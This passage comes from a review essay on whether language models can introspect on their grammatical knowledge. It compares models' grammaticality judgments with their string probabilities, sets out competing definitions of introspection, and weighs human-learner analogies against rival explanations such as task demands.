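For the main analysis, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because pairs that every model gets right cannot show which model's probabilities an answer follows. On these pairs, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A correlation of 0.25 means that one measurement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

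The answers did contain information about grammar. The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers tended to predict the other's probabilities (a correlation of 0.32). Beyond this effect of similarity, a model's answers were no better at predicting its own probabilities. Before any adjustment for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities significantly better than those of unrelated models, by about 0.03, but not significantly better than those of its twins or other relatives. After the adjustment, the answers' correlations with the probabilities of unrelated models and members of the same family were about 0.05 higher than their correlation with the model's own probabilities.

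Judging grammar might require an unusually sophisticated kind of introspection, so a second experiment tested word prediction. Models had to choose between two endings, such as "marriage" and "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh declaring his love and proposing. There were four sets of 1,000 items. One set came from Wikipedia and another from news articles of October 2024, and in both, one ending was clearly right. For the third set, Song and colleagues replaced the words in news sentences with random words of the same type, and for the fourth they strung random words together. The items in these last two sets had no right answer for all the models to agree on, so a match between a model's answers and its probabilities would be better evidence that the model had consulted those probabilities.

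The table shows the results for the OLMo models, where the control is tightest. The middle column gives the average correlation between one model's answers and the probabilities of its twins or of the OLMo models of the other size. The last column shows how much the correlation changes when the model's own probabilities are used instead.

| Material | Correlation with a relative's probabilities | Change for the model's own |
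|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all 1,048 pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News sentences | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The table also shows that the 0.25 ceiling applies only to the disputed pairs, since the correlations are much higher when the easy pairs are included.

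### How much can a null result show?

Near-identical models would make a positive result convincing, but they make a null result hard to interpret. Suppose that A's answers are a noisy reading of A's own probabilities and have no other connection with B's. Then:

r(J_A, D_B) = r(J_A, D_A) × r(D_A, D_B)

On the disputed pairs, the average correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was about 0.135. If its twin's probabilities correlated with its own at 0.95 (an invented figure), its answers would correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.128. This experiment could easily have missed a difference of only 0.007, even if the model was consulting its own probabilities.

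The unrelated models provide better evidence against the idea that models read their own probabilities in this way. The regression coefficients that Song and colleagues published imply that, on the disputed pairs, the probabilities of unrelated models correlated with each other at only about 0.2. If a model's answers were a noisy reading of its own probabilities, they should have correlated with an unrelated model's probabilities at about 0.03, but the actual correlation was about 0.10. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that most of the match between answers and probabilities does not come from models reading their own probabilities.

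The answers could still draw on the model's own grammar. A string's probability also reflects the sentence's topic and the rarity of its words, and models may differ more in how they treat these than in their grammar. If model A judged sentences using only its own grammar, and model B had learned almost the same grammar, A's answers would predict B's probabilities about as well as they predict A's own. Song and colleagues conclude that a model answers from different knowledge than it uses to assign probabilities. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the answers do not closely follow the model's own probabilities. To test the stronger one, researchers would need models whose grammars differ, just as a linguist can better tell whose grammar a judgment reflects by asking speakers of different dialects.

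Pasternak also stresses that the case against introspection rests on null results. Song and colleagues allow that a different setting, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result. Their models date from 2024 and had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. The only twins were OLMo models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the strictest control is missing for the large models that answer grammar questions best. A separate analysis of models with at least 70 billion parameters also found no significant advantage for self. On the grammar test, however, the small differences from unrelated models and members of the same family were in the direction expected if models introspect.

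### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported in *Looking Inward* that models can introspect, but only after training. They asked a model hypothetical questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as "Suppose you were asked to continue this list of animals. What would be the second character of your output?" The model could not write out any reasoning before it answered. They then ran the same prompt separately to see what the model actually wrote.

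"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on about 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

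Song and colleagues reply that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity. Llama and GPT-4o have different developers and learned from different text, so Llama may have predicted itself better simply because no other model in the comparison resembled it as closely. Training both on the same examples of Llama's behaviour does not make them equally similar to Llama. A fairer comparison would have used a model nearly identical to Llama with the same fine-tuning, which might have predicted Llama's behaviour just as well.

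A second experiment is harder to explain by similarity alone. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had therefore partly followed the change, even though the new fine-tuning data contained no questions about what the model would do.

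Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To predict the second letter of its continuation, it would internally compute the continuation and then extract the letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, which they could hardly compute before starting to answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey interprets the combined results as evidence that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because they can use their own learned abstractions, but not as evidence that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

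Self-simulation would be enough for linguists, even without awareness. If a model judged "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" by internally continuing "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the result with "is", its judgment would come from the grammar it uses to write. This would be true even if a twin could predict the judgment equally well. Changing the model's behaviour is therefore a more useful test here than comparing it with a twin, but Binder and colleagues did not apply that test to grammar.

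The results of *Looking Inward* don't directly contradict those of Song and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, its models predicted their own responses about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common response. Models that had not been trained to predict themselves did badly in both studies, and it is not known whether training would improve introspection about grammar.

### Three definitions of introspection

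Some of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Binder and colleagues count a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In practice, they gave the stronger model examples of the first model's behaviour instead of its full training data.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition: a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects that state to the report. Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times. This report fails the test because Gemini had read nothing aloud and was most likely imitating human writers.

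Comșa and Shanahan accept a model's report about its own temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. The model has no direct access to this setting. They had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW", citing how plain the sentence was. At a high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature was causally connected to the answer through the sentence Gemini had written.

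Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too many cases as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song, Lederman and colleagues would require privileged self-access, meaning that the process must give the system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could get from any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

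They repeated the temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). At almost every temperature, the models reported "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. They apparently judged the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined. In a second study, a model judging a sentence it had just written was no more accurate than a different model given only the prompt and the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

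The stricter definition is hard to apply to grammar. Anyone with an open model can compute the exact string probabilities of two sentences, using no more compute than it takes to run a prompt containing both. The model's answers could never be more reliable than this calculation. Under this definition, an open model's judgments about its own string probabilities therefore could not count as introspection, unless access to the model is the kind of special knowledge that the outsider is assumed to lack.

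A linguist can use a model's judgments to study its grammar even if the model has no privileged access to itself. Before judging a sentence, a model might write several continuations of "The keys to the cabinet" in its reasoning and notice that they all contain "are". An outsider could do the same by sampling from the model, so Song, Lederman and colleagues would not call this introspection, though Comșa and Shanahan probably would. Either way, the judgment would reveal the model's own grammar, much as a native speaker's judgment reveals theirs when they say the sentence to themselves first.

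### Self-knowledge that has little to do with grammar

Of these experiments, only the minimal-pair test compares a model's judgments of grammar with its own probabilities. The word-prediction test also concerns language, but its nonsense items provide little evidence about grammatical rules. The rest of the evidence is about whether models can introspect in general, which matters here only because that ability would make introspection about grammar more plausible.

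In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can control their internal states, using an experiment modelled on one for people. In the human version, a person tries to enlarge a circle on a screen. The circle's size depends on their brain activity, but nobody tells them how. Aoki and colleagues told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score it received after each turn. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, for example by how positive they made the sentence seem. Because the sentence never changed, an outsider reading the conversation could not work out what the score was rewarding.

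Aoki and colleagues compared sessions that rewarded one direction on the probe with sessions that rewarded the opposite. Across four models, three kinds of material, five layers and two measures, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. The effects were small, and over half came from the material on positive and negative sentiment. In the middle layer, the probe's readings on that material also rose when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control, but they note that failure on the task does not prove the ability is absent. A model might also be able to report a state it cannot control, so the result is at best indirect evidence about judgments.

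Other recent studies of self-knowledge have conflicting results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in situations such as being pressed to change an answer. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did, which resembles what Song and colleagues found for grammar. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models, using two models of about 8 billion parameters, and found that the self-trained models did no better. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained their own workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. But explanations were also better when the two models were more similar, so the objection about similarity may apply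 here too. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour even without special training.

One of the researchers behind the null result on grammar has since reported a positive result of a different kind. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats a test of Lindsey's in which researchers add a concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". This is a little like a native speaker sensing an error without being able to name it. But researchers had inserted the anomaly, and detecting it doesn't show that a model can tell from its own states that a sentence is ungrammatical.

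## Does the human case explain the gap or only make it familiar?

Most people know what it is like to follow a rule they can't state, so the words "implicit" and "explicit" make an odd result about language models easier to grasp. An explanation also has to account for why a model's answers disagree with its string probabilities, and predict which way they will disagree.

### Familiar things and explained things

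In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that, contrary to a common view, relating something to what we already accept without question is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining it scientifically. A dark night sky is familiar, yet the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued in 1826 that in a static universe with similar stars everywhere, the whole sky should be bright. Hempel explains the darkness by the expansion of the universe, which is much stranger than the darkness itself.

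A picture can be familiar without explaining anything. Hempel gives the example of a proposal that explains telepathy by saying that human minds look separate but rise from a common subconscious, like islands from one undersea continent. The picture is easy to grasp, but it doesn't indicate when telepathy should occur, so no experiment could count against it. Hempel also contrasts the "vital forces" that some biologists used to explain living things with Newton's gravity. Both are invisible, but only Newton's theory specifies how strongly the sun pulls on a planet and how the planet will move as a result.

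Friedman (1974) points out in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that everyone is familiar with radios and refrigerators, but few people understand why they behave as they do. Speaking a language is also familiar but not well understood, since researchers still disagree about which tests measure a learner's implicit knowledge. That disagreement doesn't rule out the comparison with models, because an explanation can rest on something that is itself unexplained. Friedman notes that physicists explain things by the behaviour of fundamental particles, which they have to accept as a brute fact. Whether the human case explains the gap in models depends on how the two are related.

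The philosopher J. D. Trout has warned that a sense of understanding is weak evidence of understanding, because overconfidence and hindsight can also produce it. Hempel borrows an example of a convincing but false idea from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. People thought intellectuals were less emotionally stable, so they expected better-educated American soldiers to show more psychoneurotic symptoms in the Second World War, but those soldiers showed fewer.

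Human psychology offers a precedent for a gap in either direction. A model whose probabilities are better than its answers resembles a native speaker who can't state a rule. If the answers are better, the model resembles someone who can pick a name from a list but couldn't have recalled it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) draws this second comparison for models that check facts better than they produce them. Since a natural-sounding comparison is available in both cases, sounding natural is not evidence that either one explains the gap.

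### How far an analogy holds

Physicists often compare an electric current in a wire to water in a pipe. Hempel writes out the laws behind the comparison. For water flowing at moderate speed through a narrow pipe, the volume V that passes each second depends on the pressures at the two ends, and the current I in a wire depends on the electric potentials at its ends in the same way:

V = c × (p₁ − p₂)

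I = k × (v₁ − v₂)

Doubling the length of the pipe or wire halves the constants c and k. But doubling the width multiplies the flow of water by 16 and the current by only four, so someone who knew only about pipes would overestimate the current in a thick wire. Hempel concludes that an analogy holds for particular laws, and that anyone who uses it should specify which.

The philosopher Mary Hesse suggested sorting the features of an analogy into those that the two things share, those they don't share, and those nobody has yet checked. For people and language models, the sorting might begin like this:

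- Both can use a form correctly and misjudge sentences that contain it, and both give different answers when the format of the question changes.
- Learners can pick up some rules in conversation and others in lessons, but pretraining uses one procedure for all text.
- Nobody knows whether disabling part of a model could ruin its judgments of grammar and leave its string probabilities intact, or how much its judgments depend on having read text about grammar.

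The unchecked features are the most useful for research because they suggest what to look for. Hempel gives an example. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Bigelow had compared voluntary movement to a machine that uses feedback to correct its errors. Such machines can break down by swinging wildly back and forth, so Wiener and Bigelow asked whether human movement ever breaks down in the same way. It does in purpose tremor, a disorder in which a patient reaching for an object overshoots it and the hand starts to swing uncontrollably.

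### Three tests for the comparison

These arguments suggest three tests.

1. Whatever produces the gap in people should have a counterpart in models. Successful prediction isn't enough, because, as Friedman notes, a barometer lets us predict a storm without helping us understand it.
2. The human case should yield predictions about models that could turn out false, and researchers should make them before they know the results.
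3. The comparison should do better than explanations that don't mention human knowledge. Hempel argues that once scientists have laws for a new field, they can explain its phenomena directly and drop the analogy.

The second test also depends on how specific a prediction is. One September, Freud mistakenly wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes. A patient was due that day, and Freud explained the slip as a wish that the day had already come. Hempel replies that even if slips always express wishes, it follows only that Freud would express this wish somehow, not that he would write that date. Hempel calls this a partial explanation. The claim that implicit and explicit knowledge can differ is partial in the same way, because it allows for a gap but doesn't imply which sentences will show it or whether the answers or the probabilities will be better.

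### Task demands

The most developed rival explanation is that prompts are hard for reasons unrelated to grammar. Hu and Frank took this idea from research on child development. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank reasoned that extra demands in a test should lower the scores of weaker models more, as they do with younger children. If weaker models lacked the ability, they should do equally badly however researchers tested them.

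The prediction could have failed, but it mostly held for grammar. It also held when models had to continue patterns of digits, either by writing the next digits or by choosing among given answers. Choosing helped less in larger models (p = 0.009). The trend was not statistically significant for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. An account that covers both grammar and digit patterns has an advantage over one that requires a special kind of linguistic knowledge.

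The weakness of the task-demand account is that "task demand" has no precise definition. Hu and Frank judged demands to be low when a test resembled a model's training objective or limited the possible answers. By that standard, comparing string probabilities is about as undemanding as a test can be, so models should not do better when prompted. String probabilities may have demands of their own, such as requiring the model to score a sentence it would never write. But if researchers identify these demands only after seeing which method did worse, the account will fit any result.

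### Production and comprehension

Pasternak did identify such a demand in advance. He predicted that more unusual stress marks would hurt string probabilities more than forced-choice answers, and they did. The second test requires this kind of prediction.

Pasternak proposes more broadly that string probabilities test something like production and prompts test something like comprehension. If so, the same gap should appear with other kinds of sentence that models avoid writing, besides those with odd stress marks. He lists grammatical nonsense, non-standard dialects, socially unacceptable remarks and obvious falsehoods. Strong models should judge these better when prompted than their string probabilities would suggest.

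The broader proposal does not easily explain why yes/no prompts did badly in both of his experiments. A yes/no prompt puts the sentence in the input just as a forced-choice prompt does, so it should test comprehension equally well. Unless the wording of the yes/no prompts was at fault, seeing both sentences together may matter more than having them in the input.

Direct measurement also involves something like comprehension. To score "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", a model first processes the question "Who did Phil give a book to?" and then takes each word of the reply as input when computing the probability of the next. Production and comprehension therefore overlap in a model, and the evidence supports the narrower claim about unusual output better than it supports a general division between the two.

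### Facts about language

Pasternak's other reading is that a model's judgments rest on factual knowledge of language, comparable to knowing a bread recipe. This is close to the taught-learner version of the human comparison, but it includes no claim about how learners' minds work.

On this account, judgments of grammar should behave like a model's other factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could tell if a proposed cure was right. The models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. After training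 that replaced a fact with a new version, models gave the new answer but could still accept the old one.

The models had learned to produce and to check each fact from the same sentences. A model can therefore judge better than it produces without anything like a grammar class, which removes one reason to explain a reversed gap by comparing the model to a taught learner. The pattern also resembles that of Gemma 4 31B, whose answers improved after instruction tuning while its string probabilities became much less accurate.

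The parallel with grammar is loose, however. To name a cure, a model has to find one made-up word among countless possible answers, which is much harder than saying yes or no. When researchers measure grammar directly, they supply both sentences and compare their probabilities, so the model doesn't have to come up with an answer.

### When many answers are right

Another explanation is that a question can have many right answers. A system that names one of them has to divide its probability among them, whereas a system that checks answers can accept them all. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) assumed in *RankAlign* that a consistent model's scores for producing answers should correlate with its scores for checking them. In one of their examples, a small Gemma model accepted that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". This need not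 be an inconsistency, since "dog" also completes the sentence well.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out how the scores should be related. They imagine a rational agent who is asked for, say, an example of a noble gas. The agent isn't sure which answers are right, so it considers many possible lists of right answers. Let p(v) be the probability it gives to list v. When asked whether an answer y is right, it adds up the probabilities of all the lists that contain y:

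p_V(y) = Σ p(v), over lists that contain y

When asked to name a noble gas, the agent never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. If it believes list v, it picks y from that list with probability π(y | v), which depends on how common the word is and on what else is on the list. The probability that it names y is then:

p_G(y) = Σ p(v) × π(y | v), over lists that contain y

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the average chance of picking y when the agent believes it is right. Call this a(y):

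p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a(y)

Now suppose someone asks the agent for a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, the probability that it names y is the probability that y is wrong, multiplied by b(y), the average chance of picking y when the agent believes it is wrong:

p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × b(y)

Dividing one result by the other and rearranging gives:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_G′(y)] × [b(y) / a(y)]

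If the agent is equally inclined to use a word whether it is aiming for a right answer or a wrong one, a and b are equal and the last factor is 1. The agent's confidence in an answer should then match how much more often it gives that answer when asked for a right one than when asked for a wrong one. This comparison removes the effect of the word being common.

The table shows two answers with invented figures, taking a and b to be equal.

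| Answer | Belief that it is a noble gas | Chance of picking it when it fits the request | Named as a noble gas | Named as a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oganesson | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.2970 |

The agent names hydrogen more than three times as often as oganesson, despite being almost certain that hydrogen is wrong. Dividing the fourth column by the fifth gives the odds its beliefs imply, which are 9 for oganesson and about 0.01 for hydrogen. The agent uses the same beliefs to name gases and to check them, though an observer who saw only the uncorrected figures might suspect that it had a different kind of knowledge for each task.

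Competition between right answers doesn't explain every mismatch. Because a(y) can't exceed 1, a consistent agent's probability of giving an answer is never higher than the probability it assigns to that answer being right. The same small Gemma model made "fruit" its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. If "fruit" had a higher probability after the first prompt than "Yes" after the second, competition can't explain this mismatch.

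The account also explains little about minimal pairs. In the equation for p_G, the ratio of two sentences' probabilities depends on the agent's beliefs and on the value of a for each sentence. In a well-matched pair, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and its counterpart with "is", a should be about the same for both, so a consistent agent's probabilities and judgments would favour the same sentence. The account can explain why string probability separates unpaired good and bad sentences so poorly, but not why a model's probabilities and judgments often favour different sentences within a pair.

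Rodriguez and colleagues tested the correction on three tasks, none of them about grammar. It raised the correlation between the two scores from 0.32 to 0.48 for naming members of a category, from 0.16 to 0.25 for following detailed instructions, and from 0.34 to 0.39 for writing code. Another correction, which needs less computation and is based on how probable the answer is with no question before it, raised the correlation more on the first two tasks but lowered it to 0.22 for code, although the researchers write that both corrections helped on every task. Much of the mismatch remains after either correction. The researchers acknowledge that language models aren't rational agents with consistent beliefs, and that there is no practical way to check whether a and b are equal.

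### What each account predicts

The table sets out what follows from each account if nobody adds further assumptions. The last row gives the results so far.

| Account | Larger models | Answers better than probabilities | Answers fit the model's own probabilities best | Format of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | No prediction | No, apart from chance | Yes | Some effect, as in people |
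| Taught learner | No prediction | Possible, for well-taught rules | No | Matters if it makes a rule easier to apply |
| Task demands | Gap shrinks towards zero | No | Yes, once the model copes with the question | Large effect, mostly in weak models |
| Production and comprehension | No prediction | Yes, for sentences the model rarely writes | No | Little difference between prompts that show the sentence |
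| Facts about language | Answers improve as models learn more facts | Yes, for well-documented rules | No | Little effect once the model understands the question |
| Many right answers | Gap remains even in an ideal model | Yes, when the sentences are poorly matched | Yes, after correcting for frequency | No prediction |
| Results so far | Gap usually shrinks, then often reverses | Yes in many newer models, but not for every construction | No clear advantage found | Large effects, but some disagreement probably remains |

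No account predicts everything in the last row. The native-speaker version does worst, because models' answers are often more accurate than their probabilities, and Song and colleagues found no clear sign that models consult their own probabilities. The second failure is less certain because it rests on a null result.

Task demands and learned facts about language explain the results better together than either does alone. Small models could fail because they can't handle the question, while larger ones can handle it and have read a lot about English. This would explain the size trend and the reversal without assuming that answers draw on a model's own probabilities. Pasternak likewise adds task demands to his proposal to explain why small models do badly when prompted. A combined account can fit the results more easily, so each part needs its own evidence. Task demands and Pasternak's claim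 about unusual output have some, because researchers made predictions from them and then tested those predictions. The claim that judgments of grammar rest on facts has much less, because nobody has shown that models judge well-documented rules better than equally common rules that are rarely described.

### The best case for the comparison

The strongest point in favour of the comparison is that it helped researchers interpret models' wrong answers. A person who can't state the agreement rule may still follow it perfectly, so a model that fails a question about agreement may still have learned it. Researchers who judged the OpenAI model davinci3 only by its answers would have badly underestimated what it had learned, because its string probabilities were far better than its answers.

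The comparison deserves credit for this advice, of the kind Hempel gives to analogies that guide discovery. But researchers could have reached the same advice without the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, as Hu and Frank did by drawing on research on children. The native-speaker version of the comparison also gives researchers no similar reason to be cautious about string probabilities. A researcher who treated these probabilities as a model's implicit knowledge would have underestimated the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B.

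The taught-learner version is harder to dismiss. It allows a model's answers to be better than its probabilities, and it implies that the answers needn't follow the model's own usage, since a learner who recites a textbook rule is reporting what the book says. It may even meet the first test. All pretraining text goes through the same procedure, but models could still have a counterpart to the learner's separate histories of conversation and lessons if they learned to write mostly from ordinary prose and to judge sentences mostly from grammar books and language forums. It is still unknown whether models learn this way.

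### Prediction or hindsight?

So far, the comparison with a taught learner fits language models mostly in hindsight. Ellis's 2005 account of explicit knowledge was enough to support the prediction that a model's answers would not follow its own probabilities. But a comparison with a native speaker would have supported the opposite prediction, and nothing in the human research determined which comparison to use. Song and colleagues then found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's, which counted against the native speaker and was consistent with the taught learner. Pasternak likewise arrives at the recipe reading by assuming their conclusion is right and asking what would follow.

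Scientists often choose between hypotheses after seeing the data, as a defender could fairly point out, and this is reasonable as long as they then run a new test that the chosen hypothesis could fail. The taught-learner version hasn't yet passed a test that would distinguish it from the claim that models simply know facts about English. The two make nearly the same predictions in the table, and the second needs no assumptions about human learning.

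Ellis's results suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. His learners' success in rejecting faulty sentences correlated with their knowledge of the rules, while their success in accepting correct ones correlated with their performance on an imitation test, which measures use. If models really resemble taught learners, their success in rejecting bad sentences should correlate with their ability to state the rules those sentences break, and their success in accepting good sentences should correlate with their string probabilities. Task demands give no reason to expect that split. Neither does the claim that judgments rest on facts, since it should apply equally to good and bad sentences.

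The prediction is risky even for people, because Ellis noticed the split only after he had his data. If it held for models, the comparison would have led researchers to something new, as Wiener's comparison with feedback machines did. Without such a result, the human case supplies hypotheses about the gap. The explanations that have passed their own tests concern how hard the question is and how unusual the sentence is.
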